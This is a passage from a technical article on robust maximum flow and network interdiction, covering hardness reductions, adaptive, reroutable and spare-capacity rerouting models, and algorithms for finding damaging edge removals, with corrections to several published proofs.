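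A triangle with vertices X, Y and Z is small enough to work through. No two of its vertices can share a colour, so its fractional chromatic number is 3. With ℓ = 3, the administrator can send 1 unit along each of these routes:

| Route | Stage for X–Y | Stage for Y–Z | Stage for X–Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | no label | X |
| 2 | Y | Y | no label |
| 3 | no label | Z | Z |

Both X edges lie on route 1, so removing them reduces the flow by only 1 unit. The same is true for Y and Z. Each route corresponds to a colour, and the labels along it show which vertex has that colour.

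With ℓ = 2, the unlabelled edges disappear. The unit that takes the X edge in the X–Y stage has to take Z in the next stage, because the other unit has to use both Y edges. In the last stage, it would have to take both the X edge and the Z edge, which is impossible. Splitting the flow more finely doesn't help enough. A route can use both edges of at most one label, so with 2 units of flow and three labels, some label has at most 2/3 of a unit passing over both its edges. Removing that label's two edges interrupts at least 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 units.

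The same reasoning works for any graph. A route that uses one edge with a vertex's label must use all of them. It cannot use the labels of two adjacent vertices, because those labels are on parallel edges in one of the stages. The vertices whose labels it uses therefore form an independent set, and the amounts on the routes are the weights of a fractional colouring. Conversely, any fractional colouring of total weight at most ℓ gives a suitable flow.

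### Removing the special rules

A real adversary is not bound by a compatibility graph, so Matuschke adds enough flow to the network to make attacks on incompatible pairs unattractive. In the simplest form of the construction, each edge of the chain gets a capacity equal to the number of edges in the chain. The chain for the triangle with ℓ = 3 has nine edges, so each has capacity 9, with 8 units of added flow and room for 1 unit of the original flow. For each incompatible pair, one unit of the added flow has to travel over both edges, while compatible pairs share no added flow.

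The administrator must now keep the loss to 17 units:

| Pair of edges that the adversary removes | Flow lost |
|---|---|
| Incompatible | at most 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 |
| Compatible, with the same original unit on both | 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 |
| Compatible, with different original units | 8 + 8 + 2 = 18 |

The adversary can choose any pair, but it can exceed the limit only if the pair is compatible and the original flow fails the colouring test.

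This construction still needs several commodities, which are goods with their own sources, sinks and required amounts. In an ordinary network, all flow is interchangeable, so flow that enters at one commodity's source could leave at another's sink. Matuschke prevents this by surrounding the network with extra edges. For k = 2, let M be the largest capacity inside. All but one commodity get an entry edge with M + 1 units and several exit edges with M − 1 units each. If no flow used both an entry edge and an exit edge, removing the two would interrupt 2M units, 1 more than the limit of 2M − 1, so each such pair must share at least 1 unit.

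If the entry and the exit belong to different commodities, a bypass outside the inner network supplies the shared unit. An entry and an exit of the same commodity have no bypass, so that unit has to cross the inner network from the right source to the right sink. The capacities then determine the flow of the remaining commodity.

The result is an ordinary instance of maximum robust flow with the same k. The reduction also shows that for a small budget such as k = 2, the hard part is choosing among the enormous number of ways to combine edges into routes. Checking a given flow is easy because there are few attacks.

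Papers written between 2007 and 2025 may therefore misreport the status of k = 2. Bertsimas and colleagues stated in 2013 that the path version is NP-hard for every fixed k of at least 2, citing Du and Chandrasekaran. Ridremont and colleagues still described k = 2 as proved in November 2017, months after Disser and Matuschke had made the flaw public. They contrasted it with their own fast algorithm for adaptive flows with a fixed budget, a contrast that turned out to be right but that nobody had established at the time. The correction may have spread slowly because Disser and Matuschke did not publish in a journal until February 2020. Biefel and co-authors correctly listed the question as open in *Robust static and dynamic maximum flows* in 2022, but it has since been settled.

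### Harder than NP

Matuschke proved two stronger results for budgets that can grow with the network. One is that maximum robust flow is at least as hard as every problem in the class P^NP[log]. This class contains the problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could also get immediate, correct answers to a number of NP questions that grows like the logarithm of the input size. For example, ten questions about whether a graph with 1,000 vertices has a clique of at least a certain size are enough to find the size of its largest clique, by halving the range of possible sizes each time.

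The proof uses a list of NP questions in which all the yes answers come before the no answers. A theorem by Klaus Wagner implies that deciding whether the number of yes answers is odd is as hard as any problem in P^NP[log]. Matuschke groups the questions into consecutive pairs and builds a network for each pair. The adversary can do too much damage in a pair's network only if the answers are yes and then no, and such a pair exists exactly when the number of yes answers is odd. The adversary's part of each network is a clique problem, and the administrator's part is a flow problem like the one for colouring.

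This matters for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with standard optimisation software. Such software often solves NP-hard problems as mixed-integer programs, linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. If a formulation is compact, meaning its size grows only polynomially with the network, its solutions are quick to check. So if maximum robust flow had a compact formulation, deciding whether a given guarantee is achievable would be in NP. Matuschke's result rules this out unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard complexity classes that starts with P and NP, collapses to its third level, which most complexity theorists don't expect.

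When k is fixed, this obstacle disappears because some optimal flow uses only a moderate number of routes and the administrator can check it against every possible attack. The problem is therefore in NP, and a compact formulation exists in principle.

Larger formulations can also work in practice. Mies and colleagues start with a few routes and a few attacks and solve the resulting small linear program. They add useful routes until none remain, which gives an upper limit on the true optimum because the program still ignores most attacks. Then they add missing attacks until they know the current flow's real worst-case value, which gives a lower limit. They repeat both steps until the limits meet. Finding a new route or attack is NP-hard, but it is often quick while the lists are short. On test networks with up to 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, the method usually needed a few rounds, although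 large budgets slowed it down.

Matuschke's other result is that computing the best whole-number flow is Σ₂ᵖ-hard when k is part of the input. The class Σ₂ᵖ is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one above NP, and contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some easily checked condition holds?" Here the choice is the administrator's routing, the response is the attack, and the condition is that enough flow arrives. The reduction starts from the problem of deleting a limited number of vertices from a graph so that no clique of a given size remains. One unit of flow passes through a section of the network for each vertex, and the branch it takes there records whether the administrator deletes that vertex. The adversary then looks for a clique of the given size among the remaining vertices. Without an adversary, the best whole-number flow is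 easy to compute, so the adversary raises the difficulty by at least two levels.

Nobody knows exactly how hard the version with divisible units is. It might not belong to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. When k is large, every optimal flow in some networks might need exponentially many routes, and writing one down would then take too long.

Even less is known about approximation. Strong NP-hardness rules out algorithms that get within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time that grows only polynomially as the percentage shrinks. Apart from that, nobody has shown that approximating the optimum within any particular factor above 1 is hard for divisible flows. The 2025 reduction doesn't settle this, because it relies on distinguishing between losses that differ by one unit or less, such as 17 and 18 in the triangle's network, and a near-optimal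 flow could miss the difference. Matuschke suggests extending the construction so that a near-optimal flow is also enough to determine the answer.

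## Rerouting after the attack

If the administrator can react to an attack, the worst-case value depends on which flow may move, how much a surviving edge may carry, and whether some flow may go missing. The main models combine these rules differently:

| Model | What may change after the attack | Most that a surviving edge may carry | May flow be lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive flow | All flow | Its load before the attack | Yes |
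| Reroutable flow | Only interrupted flow, from the break onwards | Its capacity | No |
| Spare-capacity rerouting | All flow | Its capacity if it lies downstream of the attack, otherwise its earlier load | Yes |

### Adaptive flows

In the adaptive model, the administrator plans a flow x, the adversary removes a set of edges μ, and the administrator then chooses a new flow y. Bertsimas and colleagues write the best worst-case value as a maximum of a minimum of a maximum:

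> max over x, min over μ, max over y of the amount that y delivers
>
> where y_e = 0 on every removed edge and y_e ≤ x_e on every other edge

In the running example, the best plan again puts 3 units on each B edge. If the adversary removes B1, the cap limits B2 to 3 units, so 3 arrive. No plan guarantees more, because the total is at most 6 and the adversary can remove the B edge that carries at least half of it.

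This is the same value as without rerouting. For k = 1, rerouting under the cap never helps if the flow has no cycles. We can then number the nodes so that every edge in use leads from a lower number to a higher one. Suppose an edge that starts at node i fails. All flow has to cross from the nodes numbered up to i to the later ones, and none of it comes back. The failed edge was one of the edges that carried it across, and the others cannot exceed their old loads, so the whole flow on the failed edge is lost.

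Bertsimas and colleagues describe the adaptive and unchangeable models as equivalent for k = 1, but circular flow breaks the equivalence. Consider this network:

| Edges | Capacity of each | Best flow without circles | Flow with circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from s to u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two from u to w | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One from w back to u | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Four from w to t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delivered before the attack** | | **4** | **4** |
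| **Delivered after the worst removal** | | **2** | **3** |

In the last column, 4 units circle between u and w and deliver nothing. But they raise the old load to 4 on each of the two edges from u to w, so either edge can take over if the other fails. The worst attack then removes one of the small edges.

In the model, x is both the flow before the attack and the limit on what each pipe can carry afterwards. Pumping oil in circles therefore keeps a pipe available, though it would be an odd policy in practice. This limit makes some sense for a pipeline that the operator has yet to build. But if the network already exists and has half-empty pipes, the limit rules out the most obvious response to a failure, which is to send more oil through them.

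With two removals, rerouting can help even without circles. In the even split from the first section, every A edge carries 2 units and every B edge carries 3. If the adversary removes A1 and B1, only 2 units arrive without rerouting. An adaptive administrator can send the 4 units that still reach v towards B2, which carries 3 of them. The original split into routes no longer matters, because the administrator can choose a new one after seeing the attack.

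The adaptive problem is therefore easier than the unchangeable one when k is small. A linear program can describe it using only amounts on edges, with one flow for the plan and one for each possible attack. Ridremont and colleagues wrote out such a program, and its size grows roughly as the number of edges to the power k + 1. For the earlier chain of 60 edges, it has about 100,000 flow amounts when k = 2 and about 300 million when k = 5. The adaptive problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed k, whereas Matuschke proved that the unchangeable problem is already NP-hard at k = 2.

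Their program needs a small correction, though. Ridremont and colleagues look only for maximum flows because they assume that starting with less flow can never leave more after the attack. They base this on a lemma about removing one edge, but the assumption fails when two are removed. In the earlier network with middle nodes p and q, the only flow that delivers 4 units leaves the edge from p to q empty, so the cap keeps that edge closed after the attack and the worst-case value is 0. The cautious flow of 3 units guarantees 1. Their program maximises the sum of the nominal value and the guarantee, which is 4 for both flows. Maximising the guarantee alone fixes this and is just as fast.

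Ridremont and colleagues would prefer a method that builds on the classical maximum flow algorithms. They illustrate the difficulty with an example that is almost the same as the running example. Most of these algorithms fill one of the B edges and leave the other empty, which guarantees nothing. The best plan is the average of the two plans that each fill only one B edge. Bertsimas and colleagues note that the worst-case value is a concave function of x, so the average of two plans guarantees at least the average of their guarantees.

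*Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* proves that the adaptive problem is NP-hard when k is part of the input, by a reduction from network interdiction. The two problems are closely related because, once x is fixed, the adversary faces an interdiction problem with the planned loads as capacities. Ridremont and colleagues ask whether finding the best plan might be easier if the administrator didn't also have to report its worst-case value.

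### Reroutable flows

Matuschke and colleagues call a path flow reroutable if, whichever single edge fails, all the interrupted traffic can still reach the sink while other traffic stays in place. When edge f fails, its traffic continues from the node where f starts and may use only the available room on the other edges:

> room on e after f fails = capacity of e − flow on e that did not cross f first

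Traffic that would have crossed f and then e no longer reaches e by its old route, so the capacity it would have used on e becomes available.

The running example has a reroutable flow of 4 units. If an A edge fails, its traffic has to leave s over the other two A edges, which can carry 4 units in total, so the administrator can send no more than 4. Any division of these 4 units among the A edges works, because the spare capacity on two of them always equals the load on the third. All 4 units can even use B1, since B2 can take them if B1 fails, although this routing guarantees nothing under the adaptive cap.

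Guaranteeing 4 units means sending less than the 6 the network could deliver when no edge fails. The rule can also reduce the guarantee to 0, depending on where a failure happens. In the earlier example of two separate routes with capacity 1, each route has its own middle node. If the second edge of a route fails, its traffic is stuck at a node with no other exit, so the largest reroutable flow is 0. An adaptive flow guarantees 1 unit in the same network because it can abandon one route and keep the other.

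#### The strict version

Strictly reroutable flows ignore the room that interrupted traffic releases. Rerouted traffic may use only the capacity that was free before the failure. The amounts on the edges determine this capacity, so the following linear program finds the largest strictly reroutable flow:

> maximise the total flow x from s to t
>
> for every edge e: x_e ≤ capacity of e
>
> for every edge f: r^f is a flow of x_f units from the start of f to t that avoids f
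>
> for every edge f and every other edge e: x_e + r^f_e ≤ capacity of e
>
> all amounts ≥ 0

The program contains one emergency flow r^f for each edge that might fail. For the chain of 60 edges, it has 3,600 amounts to choose. The administrator can split the resulting x into routes in any way.

Every strictly reroutable flow is reroutable, since released room can only help. Conversely, halving any reroutable flow makes it strictly reroutable. To see why, suppose f fails, and look at another edge e with capacity c. Before the halving, e carries K units that stay in place and D units that had crossed f first. The emergency flow adds at most c − K. Now halve both the original flow and the emergency flow. The strict rule still counts the D units, so it requires room for

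> (K + D)/2 + (c − K)/2 = (c + D)/2

units. Since D is at most c, this is at most c, and everything fits. The largest strictly reroutable flow is therefore at least half the largest reroutable flow, and the linear program gives an approximation with factor 2.

The factor cannot be improved in general. Take a route from s through p and q to t, where the edge from s to p has capacity 2 and the others have capacity 1. Add backup links in both directions between s and q and one from p to t. A backup link is a pair of edges through a node with no other exit, so it can carry emergency traffic but no planned flow, which would be stuck if the second edge failed. One unit along the route is reroutable:

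- If the edge from q to t fails, the unit returns to s over a backup link, uses the free capacity to p and continues to t over the backup there.
- If the edge from p to q fails, the unit takes the backup from p to t.
- If the edge from s to p fails, the unit takes the backup from s to q and then the edge from q to t, which is empty because its traffic came through the failed edge.

The strict rule forbids the last detour. It counts the original load on the edge from q to t as well as the emergency traffic, so the planned flow can be at most 1/2.

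#### A bound from cuts

Matuschke and colleagues found a bound for reroutable flows that is similar to the ordinary cut bound. Suppose a cut contains f and separates the node where f starts from t. If f fails, all traffic that used the cut must fit through its other edges, so that traffic cannot exceed their total capacity. In the running example, the cut made up of all three A edges has a capacity of 4 after one of them is removed, which proves that 4 is the best reroutable flow.

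In larger networks, several such cuts may each cover part of the flow, and an ordinary cut covers the rest. Matuschke and colleagues call the combination an R-cut. Its capacity is the capacity of the ordinary cut plus the capacity left in each of the other cuts after its chosen edge fails. No reroutable flow can exceed the capacity of an R-cut, but unlike in the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow may be smaller than the smallest cut. The smallest R-cut can be up to twice the largest strictly reroutable flow.

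The proof also gives a quick way to find a flow. For each edge f, the method finds the smallest cut that contains f and separates the start of f from t. If the other edges in that cut have less total capacity than f, the method lowers the capacity of f to match their total. It then computes an ordinary maximum flow and halves it. This leaves at least half of every edge's capacity free, and the halved flow on f is at most half of what the rest of any relevant cut can carry, so there is always room to reroute it. In the running example, the method returns 3 units instead of 4 because of the halving.

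If every edge of the network with backup links had capacity 1, its largest reroutable flow would be 1/2 and its smallest R-cut would be 1. The smallest R-cut can therefore be twice the largest reroutable flow. In the earlier example, the largest reroutable flow is twice the largest strictly reroutable flow. Both cannot happen in the same network, because the smallest R-cut is at most twice the largest strictly reroutable flow. The two ratios therefore multiply to at most 2, so at least one of them is at most √2 (about 1.41).

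#### What makes rerouting hard to plan

Finding the largest reroutable flow is NP-hard even if every capacity is 1 or 2. The reduction starts from the problem of finding a route that never uses both edges of any forbidden pair. For each edge in such a pair, Matuschke and colleagues add a partner edge that is always full and is the only detour if the first edge fails. The detour has room only if the interrupted traffic was already going to use the partner edge later, so a route through an edge in a forbidden pair must also use that edge's partner. The partners of the two edges in a pair lie on parallel branches, so no route can use both, and any suitable route avoids every forbidden pair. The strict version is easy because rerouting no longer depends on where each unit of flow was going.

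When all capacities are 1, any reroutable flow can be rearranged into a strictly reroutable one of the same value, and the problem becomes easy. In this case, a flow is strictly reroutable exactly when every cut that separates some nodes from t has at least 1 unit of free capacity in total. If all five edges of the running example had capacity 1, the two B edges would need at least 1 unit of free capacity in total, so the administrator could send only 1 unit.

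Goods that cannot be divided remain difficult. Even deciding whether a single unit can travel safely along one route is NP-hard when all capacities are 1. If the administrator may split the unit into halves, a simple procedure answers the question:

1. Rule out every edge whose traffic would have no escape if it failed.
2. Find the edges that all remaining routes must use. They have to carry the whole unit, so they may be too full to serve as an escape for others.
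3. Rule out any edge that depends on those full edges for its escape, and repeat from step 2.
4. If a route from s to t remains, send half a unit along each of two routes that share only the unavoidable edges. Otherwise, no reroutable flow of 1 unit exists.

Larger flows sometimes need fractions smaller than one half. Matuschke and colleagues give a network with capacities of 1 in which the best flow delivers 2 units and must use thirds. Larger versions of this network need ever smaller fractions.

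If two edges can fail simultaneously and traffic stops at the first missing edge on its route, both versions are NP-hard, even with all capacities equal to 1. In the running example, no flow withstands two failures, since the two B edges could fail together.

### Using spare capacity

Ghosh and Jaillet let flow go missing, as in the adaptive model, but allow edges downstream of an attack to fill up. They also charge p_e for each unit that the administrator plans to send over edge e, and the same again for each additional unit after the attack. A delivered unit earns 1. For a planned flow x and an attack μ, they calculate the administrator's result as

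> M(x, μ) = max over y and z of (amount delivered by y − sum of p_e z_e) − sum of p_e x_e
>
> for every node other than s: inflow of y ≥ outflow of y
>
> for every edge e that is not downstream of the attack: y_e ≤ x_e
>
> for every downstream edge e: y_e ≤ its remaining capacity
>
> for every downstream edge e: z_e ≥ y_e − x_e
>
> all y_e and z_e ≥ 0

Here y is the flow after the attack and z is the increase on each edge. An edge is downstream if it lies on a route from the start of an attacked edge to t that repeats no nodes. An attacked edge has remaining capacity 0 if the adversary destroys it completely, but the program also permits partial damage. Inflow to a node may exceed outflow because some flow can get stuck there.

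Ghosh and Jaillet search for the x with the highest worst-case result, using an iterative algorithm that simulates attacks.

In the running example with no costs, suppose the administrator plans to send all 6 units. If B1 fails, B2 fills to capacity and all 6 units arrive. If A1 fails, A2 and A3 are already full and can't take its flow, so only 4 units arrive. The worst-case value is therefore 4, and no plan can do better, because two A edges can carry at most 4 units.

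The adversary's best target has moved from the B edges to the A edges:

| Model and planned flow | Delivered if an A edge fails | Delivered if a B edge fails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 6 units | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Reroutable, 4 units | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spare capacity, 6 units, no costs | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Under the adaptive cap, the damage depends on how many edges share the flow. Two B edges carry 3 units each, so losing one is worse than losing one of the three A edges, which carry 2 units each. When edges can fill up, the damage depends instead on how much capacity remains around the failed edge. One failure reduces the total capacity of the B edges from 12 units to 6, and that of the A edges from 6 to 4. The reroutable plan has the same bottleneck, but avoids losses by not sending the 2 units that the A edges couldn't recover.

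Edge costs make a smaller plan better in the worst case. If every edge costs 0.1 per unit, sending 6 units costs 1.2 in advance, because each unit crosses two edges. The worst attack leaves 4 units, for a net result of 2.8. Sending 4 units, spread evenly at each stage, costs 0.8. The worst attack now removes a B edge, and moving its 2 units to the other B edge costs another 0.2. All 4 units arrive, so the net result is 3.0. The larger plan is better if no edge fails, but its extra 2 units don't improve the guaranteed result.

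The rule about downstream edges depends only on where the attack happens, not on how much flow it interrupts. Suppose the administrator sends 2 units, all over A1. If the adversary removes A1, the program lets A2 and A3 fill up, and 4 units arrive, twice the planned amount. This can't raise the guarantee above the planned amount, because the adversary in this model may choose to remove nothing. But "at most k removals" and "exactly k removals" are no longer equivalent. If the A edges led straight to t and the adversary had to remove one edge, 4 units would arrive even if the administrator planned to send nothing. Tying the extra flow to the interrupted amount, as the reroutable model does, would prevent this.

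#### Is the spare-capacity problem hard?

Ghosh and Jaillet state that finding the best plan is strongly NP-hard. Their proof sets all costs to 0 and limits the flow on each edge after the attack to the flow that edge carried before it. The problem then becomes the adaptive maximum flow problem, which is known to be hard.

This reduction doesn't work as written. An instance of Ghosh and Jaillet's problem specifies a network, capacities, damage, costs and an attack budget. Costs can be set to 0, but no input imposes the adaptive cap on downstream edges. Adding the cap changes the problem, since the network in the running example has a value of 3 with the cap and 4 without it. High costs cannot replace the cap, because Ghosh and Jaillet limit p_e to 1/(2L), where L is the largest number of edges on a route. Rerouting a unit therefore never costs more than half of what its delivery earns. Their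 argument shows only that a broader model, with the cap as an optional input, would be hard.

The conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a reduction directly from network interdiction proves it. The idea is to make every useful attack open up the whole network, so that the planned loads stop mattering. Take an interdiction problem with budget k and change its network as follows:

- Split each edge into two halves with a new node between them.
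- Replace each first half with k + 1 parallel copies, all with the original capacity.
- Add edges of capacity 0 from every node to every other node.

All costs are 0. The edges of capacity 0 carry no flow, but they count as parts of routes. So if the adversary removes the second half of an edge, every other edge that could still be useful is downstream and may fill to capacity. Removing copies of a first half does no damage, because at least one copy survives.

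If the administrator plans a maximum flow, the amount delivered after any damaging attack is the largest flow the surviving network can carry, so no other plan can do better. The worst-case amount is the optimal value of the interdiction problem, which Kevin Wood proved strongly NP-hard in 1993.

### When suppliers fail

In a supply chain, the adversary may disable a supplier instead of a road. *Robust flows with adaptive mitigation* (Ackermann, Diessel and Krumke, 2021) considers several suppliers and several places with demand. After some suppliers fail, the administrator may add a flow to reduce the shortage. This flow runs through the residual network, the network of possible changes from Ford and Fulkerson's argument, so it can use free capacity and cancel earlier shipments to redirect them. The aim is to minimise the worst remaining shortage.

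Losing a supplier is equivalent to losing an edge if we connect all suppliers to a common source. In the running example, the A edges could stand for three suppliers with 2 units each. If customers at t need 4 units, the other two suppliers can always cover for a failed one. If the customers need 6 units, every plan leaves a shortage of 2 when a supplier fails.

*Robust flows with adaptive mitigation* shows that even calculating the worst shortage for a given plan is NP-hard. It compares three exact algorithms. The first lists every failure scenario. The second is a simple outer linearisation, which approximates the worst-case shortage with linear constraints. The third generates constraints as needed and solves medium-sized instances efficiently.

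## How the attacker chooses which edges to remove

The best attack depends on whether the adversary moves before or after the administrator. In network interdiction, the adversary moves first and has to weaken the network itself. In the running example, it should remove an A edge, which limits every later flow to 4 units. If it moves after the administrator has chosen the adaptive plan with 3 units on each B edge, removing a B edge does more damage and leaves only 3 units.

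### Interdiction as a search for a cut

Let u_e be the capacity of edge e, and let μ_e be 1 if the adversary removes e and 0 if not. In network interdiction, the adversary solves

> min over μ, max over y of the amount that y delivers
>
> where y is a flow, at most k of the μ_e equal 1, and y_e ≤ u_e × (1 − μ_e) for every edge e

Standard optimisation software cannot handle a minimum over a maximum directly. Kevin Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) turned the problem into an integer program with a single minimum. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, derive it by first giving removed edges their capacity back and charging 1 for every unit that crosses one:

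> min over μ, max over y of (amount delivered − sum of μ_e y_e)
>
> where y_e ≤ u_e for every edge e

A unit of flow contributes 1 when it reaches t, so sending it over a removed edge contributes nothing. The administrator can leave those edges empty without changing the value.

For a fixed attack, the inner maximum is a linear program, so its dual has the same value. The dual describes a cut. Each node v gets a number a_v, which is 0 on the side of s and 1 on the side of t, and each edge gets a price b_e. Since the dual minimises and the adversary also minimises, the two merge into one program:

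> minimise the sum of u_e b_e over all edges e
>
> for every edge e from node i to node j: b_e + μ_e ≥ a_j − a_i
>
> sum of μ_e ≤ k
>
> a_s = 0, a_t = 1, and all variables are 0 or 1

An edge that crosses the cut from the s side to the t side must have either b_e = 1, which adds its capacity to the objective, or μ_e = 1, which uses one removal. Without the penalty on flow through removed edges, the dual would contain products of b_e and 1 − μ_e, and the program would not be linear.

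The program also shows what a best attack looks like. Once the adversary has settled on a cut, it should remove the k edges of that cut with the largest capacities. The flow that remains is therefore

> the minimum over all cuts of (capacity of the cut − capacity of its k largest edges)

In the running example, removing an A edge leaves the A edges with a total capacity of 6 − 2 = 4, and removing a B edge leaves the B edges with 12 − 6 = 6, so the adversary removes an A edge. The best cut to attack isn't always the one with the least total capacity. If B2 had a capacity of 1 instead of 6, the B edges would total 7, still more than the A edges' 6, but the adversary would remove B1 and leave just 1 unit.

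Some edges may be harder to destroy than others. Royset and Wood mention bridges that take one, two or three aerial sorties. Choosing which edges of a cut to remove is then a knapsack problem, in which the adversary removes as much capacity as possible within a limited budget.

Royset and Wood solve interdiction for many budgets at once by adding a penalty λ for each removal. Each edge in a cut then counts as the smaller of its capacity and λ. If all edges are equally hard to remove, the problem becomes an ordinary minimum cut with every capacity capped at λ. Subtracting kλ from the maximum flow under these caps gives a lower bound on the flow that remains after the attack. This is the same calculation as the capped program for unchangeable flows. In the running example, the best bound is 3, at λ = 3, but the true answer is 4. For k = 1, the best bound equals the flow that survives when the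 adversary moves second against the best unchangeable flow, so no choice of λ can close the gap. Royset and Wood close it by listing the cuts that could still beat the best attack found so far and finding the best removals in each. In their tests, this was 10 to 100 times faster than using a standard integer-programming solver to close the gap.

### Why interdiction is hard in general

For a small fixed k, the adversary can try removing every set of k edges and compute the maximum flow each time. If all capacities are 1, it can take the smallest cut and remove any k of its edges. But the problem is NP-hard when k is large, even if every capacity is 1 or 2.

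Drange and colleagues (AAAI, March 2026) prove this by a reduction from Clique. They start with a graph in which every vertex has the same number of links and turn the links into edges of capacity 1. They then connect s to each vertex by a large bundle of edges with capacity 2, and each vertex to t by a larger bundle of edges with capacity 1. The adversary can remove just enough edges to cut the bundles from s to c of the vertices. Those vertices can then receive flow only over links from the others. Among groups of c vertices, a clique has the fewest such links, because each of its vertices has c − 1 of its links inside the group. The adversary can therefore reduce the flow to a certain target exactly when the graph has a clique of c vertices.

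Royset and Wood credit Wood's 1993 paper with a hardness proof for directed networks in which all edges are equally difficult to remove. Drange and colleagues write that they found no earlier proof for the case of equally difficult edges. Their own proof is for undirected networks, in which flow can cross an edge either way.

The same paper shows that interdiction is W[1]-hard in k. Trying every attack on a network with m edges takes roughly m^k maximum flow calculations, and this result makes it unlikely that any exact algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with k. The proof replaces each bundle at s with a single large edge, so that the adversary needs only c removals. (The paper gives this edge half the bundle's capacity, which breaks the argument, but the full capacity works.)

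Good approximate attacks are probably hard to find too. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2015), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, connect interdiction with the densest-subgraph problem, which asks for c vertices of a graph with as many links as possible between them. In their network, s can send 1 unit to each vertex over an edge that the adversary cannot remove. The unit continues to one of the vertex's links and from there to t. To stop the flow through a group of vertices, the adversary needs one removal for every link that touches the group. With L links in the graph and L − ℓ removals, the adversary must leave at least ℓ links untouched, and flow still passes through the vertices at both ends of those links. The best attack therefore leaves flow through only the smallest group of vertices with ℓ links between them, which is a dense group.

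An algorithm that leaves at most α times the minimum flow finds a group at most α times too large. Choosing c vertices from that group at random keeps roughly 1/α² of its links. Chestnut and Zenklusen conclude that an interdiction algorithm with a factor of α would give a densest subgraph algorithm with a factor of 2α², where α may depend on the size of the network. *Downgrading to Minimize Connectivity* (2019) reports that the best densest subgraph algorithm at that time had a factor of about n^(1/4) for n vertices, or 10 for a graph with 10,000 vertices, and proves a similar connection for interdiction algorithms that may exceed the attack budget.

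Chestnut and Zenklusen also gave the first approximation algorithm for interdiction that always stays within the budget. Its factor is 2(n − 1) for a network with n nodes, so with 100 nodes it may leave up to 198 times as much flow as the best attack would. An older algorithm by Burch and colleagues returns one of two kinds of attack, and the user can't choose which. For example, the attack may either stay within the budget but leave up to twice the minimum flow, or leave no more than the minimum but use up to twice the budget.

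### Networks drawn on a surface

Pipelines and roads run over land and seldom cross without a junction, so their networks are close to planar. A network is planar if it can be drawn on paper with no edges crossing. Wollmer studied interdiction on planar networks in the 1960s, and Bertsimas and colleagues credit him with a fast algorithm for all of them. Drange and colleagues point out that the algorithm starts by drawing an extra edge between s and t, which can be done without a crossing only if both lie on the border of the same region. They solve the general planar case for undirected networks, with any capacities, in time that grows roughly as k times the square of the number of nodes.

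The algorithm for planar networks uses the fact that a cut in a planar drawing corresponds to a closed loop that crosses the cut's edges. Given any path from s to t, a loop separates s from t exactly when it crosses the path an odd number of times. The attacker therefore needs the loop with an odd number of such crossings whose edges have the smallest total capacity, not counting the k edges the attacker removes. Dynamic programming finds this loop by building it region by region.

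This works because the adversary removes edges. *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs* (2008) shows that if the adversary removes nodes instead, even a planar network with several sources and sinks can encode the densest-subgraph problem for planar graphs. Each edge of the graph in that problem becomes a sink, which loses its flow only if the adversary removes the nodes at both ends of the edge.

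Drange and colleagues also cover networks that are almost planar. The genus of a network is the smallest number of handles that must be added to a sphere so that the network can be drawn on it without crossings. A road map with a single overpass has genus at most 1. For any fixed genus, their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the capacities are whole numbers of moderate size. Each additional handle multiplies the main part of the running time by four.

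The algorithm sorts the edges by capacity and tries every dividing line between ordinary edges and large ones. It gives each large edge an artificial value M that exceeds the total capacity of the network. The total value of a cut then reveals how many large edges it contains and how much capacity its other edges have. In the running example, the total capacity is 18, so M can be 19. If A3, B1 and B2 count as large, the cut through the A edges has the value

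> 2 + 2 + 19 = 1 × 19 + 4

which means that one removal leaves 4 units. The cut through the B edges has the value 2 × 19, so it needs two removals and exceeds the budget. An algebraic technique by Galluccio, Loebl and Vondrák computes which values occur without listing all the cuts. To recognise cuts that separate s from t, the algorithm adds an edge between the two with an even larger value, which may require one more handle.

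Interdiction is hard on general networks partly because the source and sink are fixed. For an adversary who only wants to weaken the connection between any two parts of an undirected network, Drange and colleagues give a fast randomised algorithm that works for every network and every k.

### Attacking a flow that already exists

Under the adaptive rule, the adversary solves the same cut problem using planned loads instead of capacities. In the running example, the cut through the B edges now gives 6 − 3 = 3, so a B edge becomes the better target.

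If flow can't be rerouted, removing the busiest edges doesn't always destroy the most flow, because flow that crosses two removed edges is lost only once.

Consider a flow of 6 units that starts on two edges, L and R, with 3 units each. They meet at a node, and the flow continues to t over edge C, which carries 4 units, and edges D and E, which carry 1 each. Half of the flow on C comes from L and half from R. Of the remaining 2 units, the one on D comes from L and the one on E from R. With two removals, the adversary has these options, among others:

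| Edges removed | Sum of their loads | Counted twice | Flow lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and L | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C and D | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| L and R | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The most damaging attack does not remove C, even though C is the busiest edge. In larger networks, overlaps between routes create too many combinations to check when k is large, and finding the most damaging attack is NP-hard.

### When the administrator can use spare capacity

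The spare-capacity model of Ghosh and Jaillet complicates the adversary's problem further, because every removal lets the edges downstream of it fill up. They represent this with a switch π_e for each edge. If the adversary destroys edges completely, it looks for the attack that minimises the administrator's result M(x, μ), with the limits on the flow y after the attack rewritten as

> for every edge e: y_e ≤ u_e × (1 − μ_e)
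>
> for every edge e: y_e ≤ x_e × (1 − π_e) + u_e × π_e
>
> for every edge e: 0 ≤ π_e ≤ 1 and π_e ≤ number of removed edges that have e downstream

If no removal opens edge e, then π_e = 0 and the edge is limited to its planned load. Otherwise π_e can rise to 1, which raises the limit to the full capacity. A higher limit never hurts the administrator, so π_e does not have to be a whole number, and the maximum in M(x, μ) remains a linear program.

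Ghosh and Jaillet replace this maximum with its dual, as in Wood's derivation. If rerouting costs nothing, the result is

> minimise the sum over all edges e of u_e (1 − μ_e) b_e + x_e c_e + n_e d_e + h_e
>
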